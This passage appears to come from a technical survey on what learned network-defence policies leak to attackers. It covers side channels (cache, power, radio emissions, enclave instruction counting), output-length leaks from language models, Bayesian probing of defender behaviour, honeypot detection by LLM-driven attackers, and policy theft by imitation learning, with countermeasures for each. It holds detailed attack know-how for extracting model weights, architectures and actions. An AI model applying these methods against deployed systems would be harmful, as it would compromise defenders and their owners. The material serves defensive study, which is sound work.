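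Removing the shortcut stops this leak but also makes the computation slower. Duddu and colleagues suggest adding dummy computations or layers to hide a network's depth, but they warn that the delay could be a problem for systems that must respond in real time.

### Cache and memory access

A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. Programs on the same processor often share part of this cache, so one program's activity changes how quickly another can reach its own data. An attacker who runs a program on the same processor as the target can use these delays to work out which parts of the cache the target has used.

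Most of the computation in a neural network is matrix multiplication, and standard software splits large matrices into blocks of fixed size. The number of blocks therefore reveals the sizes of the matrix and the layer. Mohammadi and colleagues describe an attack called Cache Telepathy that uses this pattern. For VGG-16, a well-known image classifier, it reduced the number of possible architectures from 5.4 × 10¹² to 16. If all were equally likely beforehand, the attack leaked about 38 bits. For the more complicated ResNet-50, it left 512 candidates out of 6 × 10⁴⁶.

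Encrypting the memory doesn't necessarily help, because anyone who can watch the memory connection can still see which addresses the processor requests. An attacker can tell where one layer ends and the next begins, since each layer writes its results to memory and the next reads them back. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, researchers used this pattern on a specialised chip to narrow the possible structures of another image classifier, AlexNet, to 24. The chip also didn't store zeros, which let the researchers find the inputs at which an output became nonzero. From these inputs they recovered the ratio of each weight to its neuron's bias, a constant added to the neuron's weighted inputs.

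Sharing a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most large neural networks, creates a similar leak. When the GPU switches between two users' programs, the delay depends on what the other program was doing. Mohammadi and colleagues describe an attack that used these delays to recover a neural network's layer types and sizes.

Intel's SGX is meant to protect programs even from the machine's owner by running them in an enclave, a region of memory that the operating system cannot read. But in *Activation Functions Considered Harmful*, Spielman, Oswald and colleagues (2025) recovered exact weights from a neural network inside an enclave. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes the total through an activation function, which often involves an exponential. Software computes the exponential by different routes for different inputs. In the version supplied with SGX, any total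 above about 88.72 overflows, and the function stops early. An attacker who controls the operating system can't see the total but can count the executed instructions to tell which route the program took.

For a neuron with one input i, weight w and bias b, an input exactly on that boundary satisfies

$$wi + b = 88.72$$

The attacker chose the input i and knows the boundary, so only the weight w and the bias b are unknown. Each boundary gives one equation, so the attacker needs a second boundary to solve for both. A neuron with 11 inputs has 11 weights and a bias, so it needs 12 equations.

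Spielman and colleagues tested this on a network that predicts insurance costs, with 11 inputs and 100 neurons in its first layer. They recovered all 1,200 of that layer's weights and biases. The average error fell below 1% after some preparatory runs and about 24,000 further runs, or 20 per parameter. Deeper layers were harder to recover. In a second network, the first layer's outputs always lay between 0 and 1, which limited the values the attacker could feed into the second layer. The researchers obtained many equations for the second layer but could not determine the signs they needed to solve them.

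To carry out this attack, an attacker must control the operating system, know the program and the network's architecture, and be able to feed in arbitrary numbers. Code that runs the same sequence of instructions for every input would prevent it. Cryptographic software already works this way, but Spielman and colleagues found that machine learning software does so inconsistently. The TensorFlow functions they examined on ordinary processors were safe, but PyTorch's sigmoid, a common activation function, was not. Some functions were safe only because the compiler happened to produce code without branches. Newer Intel processors have an optional feature that stops attackers from counting instructions one by one, but attackers can still see coarser traces of memory use.

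### Power use and electromagnetic emission

Transistors draw current when they switch, and the number that switch depends on the data. Different kinds of layer therefore produce different patterns of power use, and a single recording of power use can show where one layer ends and the next begins. Recovering weights takes many recordings. For each possible value of a weight, the attacker predicts how power use should vary with the input and keeps the value whose prediction best matches the recordings.

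These attacks usually require a probe on or close to the chip, but Mohammadi and colleagues report a remote attack that recovered input data from reprogrammable chips in the cloud. Inputs can leak even when the attacker knows nothing about the network. In one experiment in their survey, a classifier trained on electromagnetic recordings correctly identified, about 88% of the time, which handwritten digit a network was processing.

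Mohammadi and colleagues also describe BarraCUDA, an attack that recovered weights and biases from a small commercial GPU board. The attackers already knew the network's architecture, chose its inputs, and placed a probe next to the chip. They needed about 15 million recordings, which took ten days.

Architecture leaks over much longer distances. *Peering Inside the Black-Box* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues, NDSS security symposium, February 2026) presents ModelSpy, an attack that uses the continuous radio signal emitted by a GPU's clock circuits and voltage regulators. A running neural network changes how often the GPU reads and writes its memory, which changes the signal's strength. Each type of layer uses memory differently, so the signal reveals a rough outline of the architecture.

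Xiao and colleagues trained a neural network to convert the signal into a list of layers. Radio recordings are noisy and slow to collect, so the team trained it first on logs of memory activity from their own GPUs and then on a smaller set of recordings. In tests on five consumer GPUs, it identified layers with 97.6% accuracy, compared with 92.5% when trained without the memory logs. It identified the layers' settings, such as filter sizes, with 94.0% accuracy.

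Despite the 97.6% figure, the reconstructed layer sequence for ResNet-101, a deep image classifier, was only about 80% similar to the original. Further tests show that the results also depend a good deal on conditions. Except in the last row, the target is a single GPU model.

| Condition | Accuracy in identifying layers |
|---|---|
| Five metres away | 86.7% |
| Seven metres away | 42.3% |
| Behind glass, wood or concrete | About 96% |
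| Trained on one software library, tested on another | 66.9% to 82.8% |
| Trained on one generation of GPU, tested on another | 70.5% on average |

Xiao and colleagues report a working range of six metres, and of more than ten metres in a preliminary test with a larger antenna.

ModelSpy recovers no weights, so Xiao and colleagues had to train the reconstructed architectures, using the same data as the originals. The resulting networks were within one percentage point of the originals' accuracy. The reconstructed architecture also made it easier to fool the original classifiers. Xiao and colleagues trained a stand-in with that architecture, altered images until the stand-in misclassified them, and showed the same images to the original. These images fooled the original about 23 percentage points more often on one image collection, and 20 on another, than images made using a mixture of common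 architectures.

One possible defence is to mask the signal with radio noise. A Wi-Fi access point one metre from the GPU lowered the attacker's accuracy in identifying layers by almost nine points, but at two metres it had hardly any effect. The GPU's signal covers a wide band, so a jammer strong enough to hide it could also disrupt Wi-Fi. Xiao and colleagues also suggest running dummy networks on the same GPU, but this can slow the real one considerably.

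### The length and timing of a language model's output

A language model produces its answer one token at a time, and each token takes roughly the same time. The total response time therefore reveals the approximate length of the answer, even if the answer is encrypted and sent all at once. An operator can stop the leak from drafted tokens, described earlier, by switching drafting off, but can't switch off token-by-token generation.

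In *Time Will Tell*, Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024) studied what a network eavesdropper can learn from the length of a model's answers. Translation models need more tokens for some languages than for others. Given 50 translations into the same language, the eavesdropper used response times and encrypted message sizes to identify that language, with average precision between 76% and 83% on three models. When language models sort texts into two classes and explain their choice, the explanations tend to be longer for one class. Over the internet, the eavesdropper correctly identified GPT-4o's choice 74.7% of the time.

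A defender that used a language model to explain its decisions would have the same weakness if the model wrote longer explanations for isolating a host than for leaving it alone. An intruder on the network could then infer the action from the delay.

Zhang and colleagues tried asking the models for an explanation of exactly 60 words. With GPT-4o, this cut the attack's success rate from 88.2% to 61.9%. If the two classes are equally likely and the errors are symmetric, the leak fell from about 0.48 bits per answer to 0.04. The instruction did not help with Gemma 2, a smaller open model, where the success rate went from 79.3% to 80.3%.

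Padding every answer to the longest expected length is more dependable, but the added delay depends on how much the answers vary in length. Padding would increase response times by an average of 93% for one translation model, which needs about twice as many tokens for Korean as for other languages, and by about 13% for the other two.

### What carries over to a learned defender

A defender's policy is easy to study. The network is small, it runs the same code at every step, and the steps may come at regular intervals, so an attacker can easily line up thousands of recordings. A network for the four-host example might have 4 inputs, two layers of 64 neurons and 9 outputs, for a total of 4,928 weights and 137 biases, far fewer than most of the image classifiers above.

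A small policy also has advantages for the defender. ModelSpy was less accurate on layers that finish quickly. It estimated the settings of fully connected layers with 84.2% accuracy, and those of a common type of recurrent layer, which carries information from one step to the next, with 78.3%. A policy this small may not need a GPU, in which case ModelSpy's results don't apply directly. Making decisions at regular intervals also limits how fast an attacker can collect data. At one decision per second, the 15 million recordings that BarraCUDA used would take about 174 days. An attack on a simpler chip might need far fewer, but if the defender gets new weights every few weeks, the attacker would still have to start again each time.

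Spielman and colleagues' attack also relies on choosing input numbers freely until a neuron reaches a boundary, but an alert bit can only be 0 or 1. They expect that an attacker limited to restricted inputs could recover the weights only partially, and by a slower method. Four alert bits allow only 16 possible observations, so anyone able to submit them could count the responses to each and ignore the weights. Weight recovery would be more useful against a defender with many numerical inputs.

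Several of these attacks require so much access that the attacker would have better options. Someone who controls the operating system of the defender's machine can usually switch the defender off or feed it false alerts, unless the owner has separately protected against that. A more realistic attacker shares a cloud server or GPU with the defender, or can get close to the hardware, but doesn't control it.

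An intruder elsewhere on the defended network may be able to observe only network traffic. Suppose the defender sends a command to a host when it restores or isolates that host, and sends nothing when it monitors. Encryption hides the command, but an eavesdropper can still see that a message was sent and to which host. To hide which host it is acting on, the defender could send every host an encrypted message of the same size at every step, with most of the messages having no effect. In the four-host network, this would take four short messages per step.

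Architecture alone doesn't reveal a policy. If the weights that lead to "restore host 2" in the example network were swapped with those that lead to "monitor", the layers, run time and memory pattern would stay the same, but the network would restore host 2 whenever it would previously have monitored, and monitor whenever it would have restored host 2. Similarly, the three retrained versions of KEEP, a real defender, have the same architecture but widely different scores. An attacker can also read the architecture of a published defender like KEEP from its code instead of measuring it.

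An attacker can still use the architecture. The sizes of the first and last layers suggest how many signals the defender receives and how many actions it has. Recurrent layers would show that the defender remembers earlier alerts, so an attacker would have to account for that memory when planning. The weight attacks by Spielman and colleagues and in BarraCUDA both required the attacker to know the architecture in advance.

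Leaked inputs and actions are more valuable because they concern the policy directly. An intruder who already sees some of the defender's reactions can match them with alerts leaked through a side channel, which gives the state and action pairs needed to copy the policy. An intruder can use a leaked action immediately, as in the game with two guards.

The last step of a policy network's calculation needs particular care. It is usually a softmax, a function that uses exponentials to turn scores into action probabilities. Spielman and colleagues found that the safety of PyTorch's softmax depends on the processor. In the code they examined, memory access didn't depend on the input if the processor supported certain instructions, but the library switched to an unsafe version if it didn't. The code that then randomly draws an action should also follow the same execution path whichever action it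 selects.

### Countermeasures and their costs

Mohammadi and colleagues compare defences by the leaks each one addresses and by its drawbacks, which they describe but do not measure. The table lists the most relevant of these defences, along with measures that apply to a defender's responses.

| Countermeasure | Leaks it reduces | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed response time | Run time, output timing | Every response is as slow as the slowest |
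| Code with one route for all inputs | Run time, memory access | Rewriting and checking software |
| Batching | Timing of single decisions | Waiting for the batch |
| Dummy operations | Cache, run time | More computation and delay |
| Added electrical noise | Power, emissions | More power |
| Masking data with random values | Power, emissions | Delay and some extra power |
| Shielding and filtering | Power, emissions | Money and space |
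| Dividing the cache between programs | Cache | Less memory for each, slower shared machines |
| Isolated hardware | Cache, shared GPU | A machine with spare capacity |

A defender with a small policy can easily keep its response time fixed. The example network needs about 4,900 multiplications, which a modern processor can finish in well under a millisecond. If the defender acts once per second, it can hold every decision until the end of that second without any extra computation. The deadline has to allow for the slowest case, though, because a late response reveals that something unusual happened. Longer waits make the defender less secure. Under the rewards used earlier, it loses 2 points for each step an intruder spends on one host, so delaying every response by a whole step would add 2 points to the loss from each such intrusion.

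Batching means computing or releasing several decisions together, so that an observer can time only the group. A defender that collects the alerts from all four hosts and releases its commands together hides how long each decision took. Batching on a server doesn't automatically do this. Zhang and colleagues expect their attack to work despite the usual batching of language models, because the server still produces each answer one token per round, and longer answers take more rounds.

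Added noise works best for secrets that change. If random delays vary ten times as much as the difference the attacker is looking for, a single measurement is almost useless, but averaging 400 measurements reduces the noise by a factor of 20, to half the size of that difference. Noise is therefore a weak way to hide the weights of a frozen defender, which stay the same while the attacker keeps averaging. It hides actions reasonably well, because each random choice of action happens once and the attacker can measure it only once. Masking protects the weights better than noise does, because it combines the data with fresh random values in every run, so that power use no longer follows the real values.

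Mohammadi and colleagues report that shielding causes almost no delay but is expensive and used mainly in military and industrial equipment. Shielding is worth considering if a stranger could get within a few metres of the hardware. Ordinary walls aren't a substitute, because they had little effect on ModelSpy.

Running the policy on its own hardware prevents cache and GPU-sharing attacks, which depend on the attacker's code sharing that hardware. A small policy can run on an inexpensive machine, so the cost is mostly in buying and maintaining it. An enclave on a shared machine isolates the policy less well, as the SGX attack demonstrates. Isolation does not hide the machine's radio emissions or the timing of the messages it sends.

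For most learned defenders, the sensible first steps are to run the policy on a separate machine, use software that follows the same execution path for every input, and send messages of fixed size at fixed times. These steps are practical because the policy is small. Masking and shielding make sense only where an attacker could get near the hardware. All of this assumes that the weight file is secure, since someone who can copy it has no reason to measure the computer. None of these measures can hide the restoration of a host from an intruder who has just lost access to it.

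## What the defender's visible responses give away

An intruder whose foothold disappears learns that the defender restored that host, and roughly when. After losing enough footholds, the intruder can start to predict the next restoration. How soon this happens depends on how much each response reveals and how many responses the intruder can provoke before losing access to the network.

### What an intruder can read from a response

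Suppose an intruder runs the same software on hosts 1 and 3 in the four-host network. The defender restores host 1 at the next step but leaves host 3 alone for ten steps. Perhaps the defender missed the software on host 3, or its policy requires stronger evidence there, or restoring host 3 would interrupt too many users. The intruder can't tell which explanation is right from one intrusion. But if the pattern repeats, the intruder has a reason to prefer host 3 whichever explanation is right.

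When a defender isolates nodes, it reveals where it is willing to cut the network. In one set-up of the 100-node network that Han and colleagues studied, one of the best policies isolated four particular nodes in a fixed order and preserved 92 nodes. An intruder who encountered those cuts once could expect them again from a defender with a frozen policy in the same situation. But several other sequences worked equally well, so a separately trained defender might cut elsewhere.

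An attacker can also learn from how quickly the defender responds. At each step that a foothold survives, the defender could have restored the host but didn't, so one long-lived foothold can reveal as much about the defender's policy as several short ones.

### Updating beliefs over candidate policies

The simplest way to model this learning is to give the intruder a short list of policies that the defender might be using. Suppose there are two candidates. Policy A restores a suspicious host with probability 0.9 and policy B with probability 0.6. The intruder repeatedly does something that makes a host look suspicious and sees whether the defender restores it. Each such attempt is a probe. Bayes' rule then updates the odds between the candidates:

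$$\frac{P(A \mid a_1,\dots,a_n)}{P(B \mid a_1,\dots,a_n)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \prod_{t=1}^{n} \frac{\pi_A(a_t \mid o_t)}{\pi_B(a_t \mid o_t)}$$

Here a_t is the defender's response to probe t, and o_t is the alert pattern it produced, which the intruder has to guess. Each restore multiplies the odds in favour of A by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. Each failure to restore divides them by 0.4/0.1, or 4, which is a larger change because failures are rare under A.

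Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the evidence from separate probes adds up. If A is in use, the average gain per probe is

$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.6} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.4} \approx 0.226$$

in nats, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies' responses, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are. An intruder who starts with even odds and wants 100 to 1 needs ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, which takes about 20 probes. If B is in use, each probe yields about 0.311 nats and 15 are enough.

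Twenty is only an average. The typical result under A is 18 restores and 2 failures, which gives odds of about 92 to 1 in favour of A. But in about 13% of cases A fails to restore the host four or more times out of 20, and the odds are then 2.6 to 1 or lower. The intruder would then have to continue or act on weak evidence. An intruder might also learn quickly, since the odds in favour of B reach 64 to 1 if a foothold survives three steps in a row while the defender sees it as suspicious.

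Similar policies are much harder to tell apart. If the alternative to A restores the host with probability 0.85 instead of 0.6, each probe yields only about 0.011 nats, and reaching odds of 100 to 1 takes about 420 probes. An intruder may quickly find out that a defender is aggressive without learning its exact probabilities. That is enough for many plans, because an attack that works against a restore probability of 0.9 usually works against 0.85 as well.

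The candidate list may omit the real defender. *A Dynamic Games Approach to Proactive Defense Strategies against Advanced Persistent Threats* (2019) uses Bayes' rule in a game where attacker and defender each update a belief about the other's hidden type. When a player sees an action that no type on the list would take, the rule can't be applied, and in that model the player returns to the initial belief. A less extreme error is harder to spot. If the real defender restores with probability 0.75, an intruder who considers only A and B will usually become increasingly confident in one of them, although both are wrong.

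An attacker who wants to do more than choose from a list can train a full copy of the defender on the recorded responses, or try to infer what the defender is protecting. Both need much more data than 20 probes provide.

### The price of probing

A restore removes one of the intruder's footholds, which they may be able to regain, but being noticed is worse. Suppose each probe has a 0.05 chance of being recognised as deliberate, after which the defender's operators remove the intruder from the network for good. The probability that all 20 probes go unnoticed is then 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

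| Chance that each probe is noticed | Chance that 20 probes go unnoticed | Most probes with at least an even chance of staying unnoticed | Typical odds after that many probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 68 | Several million to 1 |
| 5% | 36% | 13 | 19 to 1 |
| 10% | 12% | 6 | 4 to 1 |
| 20% | 1% | 3 | 2 to 1 |

Evidence about the defender's policy grows steadily with the number of probes, while the intruder's chance of staying unnoticed falls by a constant factor with each probe. A defender that notices one probe in five therefore reveals almost nothing before the intruder is gone, even though its policy is no more secret than that of a defender that notices one in a hundred.

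Probing more quietly doesn't necessarily help. Suppose a quieter probe triggers an alert only half the time, and the defender never restores a host without an alert. The intruder then sees a restore with probability 0.45 under A and 0.3 under B, and each probe yields only 0.05 nats. Reaching odds of 100 to 1 takes about 92 probes. Even if the chance of being noticed also falls by half, to 2.5% per probe, the intruder gets through all 92 unnoticed only about 10% of the time, compared with 36% for the noisier method.

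This protection works only if the defender or a person reading its reports recognises that the probes form a pattern. A defender that restores each host and keeps no memory of it gives the intruder a new observation every time, and the intruder can continue for as long as they can get back in. This is true even with a high restore rate, such as that of Policy A, which responds to nine probes out of ten.

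A defender that reacts early may mistake harmless users for attackers, because they also set off alerts. *Simulation of Attacker Defender Interaction in a Noisy Security Game* (2022) models a game in which each attacker action triggers an alert with some probability and false alerts also occur. The penalty for ending the game when nobody is attacking is so large that the defender waits until an attack is almost certain. An attacker who knows the defender's threshold for ending the game, and can see how close the game is to it, should keep acting until the threshold is reached and then leave. The threshold is part of the defender's policy, so an intruder would probe for it.

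A rational attacker also stops watching once another observation is worth less than it costs. In 2013, An, Brown and colleagues, in *Security Games with Surveillance Cost and Optimal Timing of Attack Execution*, proved a limit on how long this can take. Their attacker watches where the guards are, updates a belief about the defender's mixed strategy, and pays a fixed cost λ for each observation. If every mixed strategy seems equally likely at the start, the attacker always strikes once the number of observations exceeds

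$$\frac{M}{\lambda} - N - 1$$

where N is the number of possible guard placements and M is the largest difference, over all targets, between what the attacker gets from an unguarded target and from a guarded one. The limit exists because each observation changes the belief less than the one before, while its cost stays the same.

The earlier game with two guards and four targets has M = 3 and N = 6. The attacker makes at most 54 observations when each costs 0.05, and at most 9 when each costs 0.2. At a cost of 0.5, the attacker strikes without observing. The attacker may stop well before these limits. In experiments by An, Brown and colleagues, a defender that accounted for the attacker's stopping decision did significantly better than one using the best earlier methods.

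More observations don't always help the attacker. *Security Games with Limited Surveillance*, by An, Kempe and colleagues, gives an example with one guard and two targets worth 1 and 0.99. An attacker who makes one observation sees one target guarded and attacks the other, so the defender does best by guarding both about equally and loses 0.497 on average. An attacker who makes two observations may see each target guarded once. The targets then seem equally well protected, so the attacker chooses the more valuable one. The defender can exploit this by guarding that target about 61% of the time, which reduces the average loss to 0.469.

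This works only because the attacker trusts a simple count and doesn't ask why the defender would choose those probabilities. The defender must also know how many observations the attacker will make, and An, Kempe and colleagues warn that a wrong estimate could backfire seriously. Making each observation riskier for the attacker is a safer way to limit what they learn, since it works whatever they believe.

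### The habits of two CAGE 2 defenders

How regularly defenders behave after training has to be measured. Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, examined two open-source defenders from the second CAGE challenge over 9,000 simulated episodes. They took each host's true condition from the simulator, whereas the defenders saw only alerts. They then simplified the large set of possible states and actions and tracked important events, such as an attacker taking over a host and the defender removing the attacker.

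The defenders generally cleared an infiltration within one or two time steps of the exploit, and some restores were immediate. The analysis also identified each defender's default action. Some other important actions left the network's state unchanged between 40% and 99% of the time.

The clearing times are the most useful of these findings to an intruder, because any plan that needs the same foothold for three steps or more will probably fail against these defenders. But they aren't enough to identify the exact policy. If each policy gets a new chance to restore the host at every step, policy A clears the host within two steps 99% of the time and policy B does so 84% of the time, and both rates fit the description "generally within one or two steps".

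Claypoole and colleagues had much more information than an intruder would. They had complete logs, including the state of hosts the attacker never reached and the defender's actions across the network. An intruder sees only the hosts they control, and only during one intrusion. They might never discover the default action if it doesn't affect those hosts, and they would miss most of the actions that changed nothing.

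An attacker who targets a published defender can avoid most of these limits by running it in the simulator and collecting the same logs. Those logs would describe the public version, so the attacker would still have to check that the deployed defender behaves the same way. That may take only a few probes, since the attacker has a specific prediction to test.

### Telling decoys from real hosts

A honeypot is a decoy system that imitates a real one. Legitimate users have no reason to contact it, so any contact suggests an intruder. It stops being useful as a trap once the intruder recognises it, usually from its own responses.

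Decoys can be very effective against attackers that don't look for them. In the analysis by Claypoole and colleagues, decoy services blocked up to 94% of the exploits that would have directly given the attacker privileged access to a host. Those attackers follow fixed rules, so the result is weak evidence of how well decoys would work against an attacker that learns to recognise them.

Conventional honeypots are often easy to recognise because many copies run the same imitation software. *Gotta catch 'em all* (2021) identified 21,855 honeypots. The paper's own probes detected all of them and third-party services only 33.9%, but the total excludes any honeypots that every method missed. Network delays can also reveal a honeypot. According to the survey *SoK* (2025), the delays of Honeyd, a program that simulates many hosts at once, could differ from those of real systems by a factor of ten.

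Newer honeypots use language models to generate plausible replies to an intruder's commands. *SoK* lists four ways they fail: the model doesn't recognize the command, replies in the wrong format, gives an unbelievable result, or contradicts an earlier reply. Their timing is also an unsolved problem, because a language model has to generate a directory listing token by token, while a real system returns one almost instantly.

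Even a decoy without obvious faults can show up in the statistics of the whole network. In *Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games* (2025), each host sends one of two signals, and the attacker doesn't know which hosts are honeypots. The attacker does know the share p of hosts that are honeypots and the rate γ at which normal hosts send a certain signal. If the overall rate of that signal is P, the attacker estimates the honeypots' rate as

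$$\hat\sigma = \gamma + \frac{P - \gamma}{p}$$

Suppose that 20% of hosts are honeypots, normal hosts send the signal 30% of the time, and the overall rate is 40%. The honeypots must then send it 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a host that sends the signal has a 40% chance of being a honeypot, up from 20%. If honeypots sent it at the normal rate, the signal would not help the attacker identify them. Having few honeypots also helps the defender, because the attacker estimates their rate by dividing by their share of hosts, and a small share magnifies errors. In this example, an error of 2 percentage points in the overall rate causes an error of 10 points in the honeypots' estimated rate.

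An adaptive decoy tries to close such gaps by changing how it looks and responds. In the bachelor's thesis *Adversarial Honeypot Detection and Deployment with Reinforcement Learning*, Ouwehand (2026) trained an attacker and a defender in a simple simulated network. The attacker probes hosts under a limited budget and labels each one as real or decoy. The defender can change features such as response times, the text services use to identify themselves, and signs of the operating system.

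The trained attacker labelled 91.6% of hosts correctly over 1,000 test networks when the decoys didn't adapt. Against a trained defender, its average accuracy fell to 77%, and it labelled about 18 hosts per network instead of 22. Ouwehand concludes that the attacker still had the advantage, because 77% is far above the 50% expected from guessing.

That comparison may overstate the attacker's advantage. In a separate test, a fixed detection rule found every decoy when the defender made random changes but only 18% of decoys when the defender was trained, and its accuracy over all hosts fell from 73% to 48%. If the rule misjudged real hosts equally often in both cases, about 30% of hosts were decoys, so an attacker that called every host real would be right about 70% of the time. If the contest between the two trained programs had the same mix of hosts, this estimate implies that adaptation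 removed most of the attacker's advantage.

In the same test, the defender's decoys evaded the detection rule much better than randomly altered ones, but their features were further from those of real hosts. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence rose from 5.93 to 11.28. Training had rewarded the defender for beating one rule, so it hid the features that the rule checks and let others become less realistic. An attacker with a different test might find these decoys easily. Ouwehand notes that the two sides were not repeatedly retrained against each other, so the results don't show how long either advantage would last.

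*Say Shibboleth* (2026) reports that Rouxii, an attack program that uses a language model to reason about its observations, correctly identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its instructions included specific clues, and in 19% without them. The same model evidently depended on those clues, which favours a defender whose decoys aren't publicly documented. As reported, the figures cover only honeypots, so a program that called every host a honeypot would score 100%. How often Rouxii mistakes real hosts for honeypots matters just as much.

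*Say Shibboleth* also describes decoys built for these attackers. AgentSnare adds fake files and services during an attack, based on what the attacker has done so far, and AgentTrap gives fake responses that build on one another. Such decoys may avoid the contradictions that expose simpler ones, but the attacker can see them adapt. A real server doesn't usually acquire new files related to whatever an intruder has just searched for, so an attacker who noticed such files appearing could use them as a clue.

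An attacker can benefit from suspecting that a host is a honeypot, even without being certain. In *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) treat recognizing honeypots as a problem of allocating a limited budget. Their attacker drops the most suspicious hosts at the start and ranks the rest by how genuine they seem, how serious their weaknesses are and how much of the budget it has already used on them. After breaking into a host, it reassesses the evidence and leaves if the host now looks like a decoy. In a test network with 12 genuine hosts and 8 honeypots, they found that this approach let the attacker allocate its budget effectively.

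Xie and colleagues' test network made honeypots easier to recognize than they might be elsewhere. One of the main clues was whether a compromised host could open connections to the outside. They allowed these connections from genuine hosts but blocked them from honeypots, as operators often do to contain an intruder. Many well-run companies also block outgoing connections from real servers, so on their networks the same attacker could mistake a genuine server for a decoy and abandon it after breaking in.

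## Copying a policy by imitation

An attacker can train a copy of the defender on records of its behavior, rather than just choosing the closest match from a short list of candidate policies. Engineers already use imitation learning methods to teach robots from human demonstrations, and these methods work equally well when the demonstrator is another program, even if its owner hasn't consented.

Most of the evidence comes from two early studies. In 2019, Behzadan and Hsu imitated policies to attack the originals. A year later, Chen, Guo and colleagues formalized the problem in *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit* and gave a method for attackers who don't know which algorithm trained the target.

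### Two kinds of copy

Chen and colleagues separate two goals. Accuracy extraction aims for a copy that earns about the same reward as the original. Fidelity extraction aims for a copy that takes the same actions, including the bad ones. If a_t is the original's action in state s_t and â_t is the copy's, the two conditions are

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t)-\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,\hat a_t)\right|\le\delta, \qquad \mathbb{E}\; d\big(a_{1:T},\hat a_{1:T}\big)\le\xi$$

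where d measures the distance between the two policies' action distributions, and δ and ξ are the errors the attacker will accept.

A copy can earn about the same reward as the original policy while choosing different actions. Suppose that restoring host 2 and isolating it protect the four-host network about equally well. A copy could then isolate the host whenever the original would restore it and lose little or no reward, but an intruder who practised against that copy would have prepared for the wrong response.

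While a company that steals a policy to avoid paying for one needs only a copy that does the task well (accuracy), an attacker needs one that acts as the original does (fidelity), above all where the original makes mistakes. If the defender tends to ignore alerts on host 3, a copy that handles them properly is a better defender, but the attacker can't use it to find that weakness.

### Why extraction is a form of imitation

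An imitation method takes pairs of states and actions and returns a policy that meets the fidelity condition, meaning that its actions are close to the demonstrator's. Chen and colleagues prove that the copy also meets the accuracy condition if the actions on which it differs are worth at most δ in total. For example, if the copy differs on 3 of 500 steps and each step is worth at most 1 point, the rewards differ by at most 3 points.

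The proof compares the two policies on the same sequence of states. This is a serious restriction, because in practice a different action leads to a different next state, which the recordings may not cover. In Cart-Pole, the pole-balancing task in both studies, a few wrong pushes let the pole fall, so the attack by Behzadan and Hsu needed only a handful of false readings per episode. Small errors also accumulate. A copy that matches the original 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of matching it for 100 steps in a row.

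For this reason, copying the recorded actions one state at a time is often not enough. The attacker also has to train the copy in the environment, or a simulator of it, so that the training covers the states the copy's own errors lead to.

### Identifying the training algorithm

Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know the target's training algorithm, so they first identify it from five candidates: DQN, PPO, A2C, ACER and ACKTR. DQN estimates the long-term value of every action and takes the action with the highest estimate. The other four are actor-critic methods, which train a policy alongside a second network that estimates how well the policy is doing.

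For each algorithm, they trained 50 "shadow" models on each of two tasks, Cart-Pole and the video game Pong, and recorded 50 sequences of actions from each model. They then trained a classifier to identify the algorithm from a sequence of 200 actions, without seeing the states. In Cart-Pole its average accuracy was 82.4%, compared with 20% for guessing. A recurrent network did much better than three simpler kinds of classifier, which scored between 45% and 60%, so the order of the actions evidently carries much of the information. Accuracy was higher in Pong, which has six possible actions, than in Cart-Pole, which has two.

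The 82.4% may be too high. Chen and colleagues split the recorded sequences at random into a training set and a test set, so sequences from the same shadow model could appear in both, and the classifier could have learned to recognise individual models. Their second test is more convincing because it used newly trained targets with altered settings. Changing the learning rate or doubling the training time left the average between 78% and 80%. Adding a layer to the targets' networks had a larger effect.

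| Algorithm that trained the target | Default settings | One extra layer |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 99% | 65% |
| DQN | 95% | 96% |
| A2C | 82% | 72% |
| ACKTR | 82% | 66% |
| ACER | 54% | 59% |
| Average | 82.4% | 71.6% |

An attacker can also run the target several times and take the most common answer. Most of the effort goes into training 250 shadow models per task, which the attacker does once and can reuse against other targets in the same environment. Against a network defender, the attacker would have to train hundreds of defenders in a simulation of the victim's network and then watch 200 consecutive actions, most of which an intruder can't see.

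### Training the copy

The attacker makes the copy with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains the copy against a second network, the discriminator. The discriminator receives pairs of states and actions and estimates whether each pair came from the copy or the original. The copy's reward is higher when the discriminator classifies its behaviour as the original's.

In the four-host network, suppose the original restores host 2 after the alert bits 0100 with probability 0.7, and the copy does so with probability 0.9. If both meet this alert equally often, an ideal discriminator gives a restore a 0.7/(0.7 + 0.9), or 44%, chance of coming from the original. The copy therefore receives slightly less reward for restoring and slightly more for the actions it chooses too rarely, until its probability of restoring settles near 0.7. Because the copy generates its own sequences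 during training, the discriminator also penalises it for reaching states that the original never visits.

Chen and colleagues tested the copies only in Cart-Pole, with targets trained by PPO and DQN. They made 30 copies for each comparison. Copies often reached the target's reward when trained with the target's own algorithm, but rarely when trained with a different one. In one PPO example, the first round of imitation fell short and the second matched the target completely. The attack repeats until a copy earns enough reward, so the attacker must be able to measure reward, although the paper lists only states and actions as what the attacker observes.

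To measure fidelity, they gave the copy and the original the same states, drew 100 actions from each and calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions. This adds up how far each distribution lies from their average and is 0 when they are identical. For PPO, the divergence was below 0.05 in 97% of states, about the same as when they compared the original with itself.

A copy can meet that threshold and still favour the opposite action from the original. For example, if the original pushes the cart left with probability 0.59 and the copy does so with probability 0.41, the paper's formula gives a divergence of about 0.03, which counts as close. The difference may not matter for predicting averages over many steps, but it could mislead an attacker who needs to know the most likely response to one particular move.

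The comparison with shadow models is more informative. These policies, trained from scratch with the same algorithm as the target, behaved very differently from it, while the imitation did not. The imitation's fidelity must therefore have come from the recordings. The widely different scores of the retrained KEEP defenders also support this conclusion.

### Copying from a short recording

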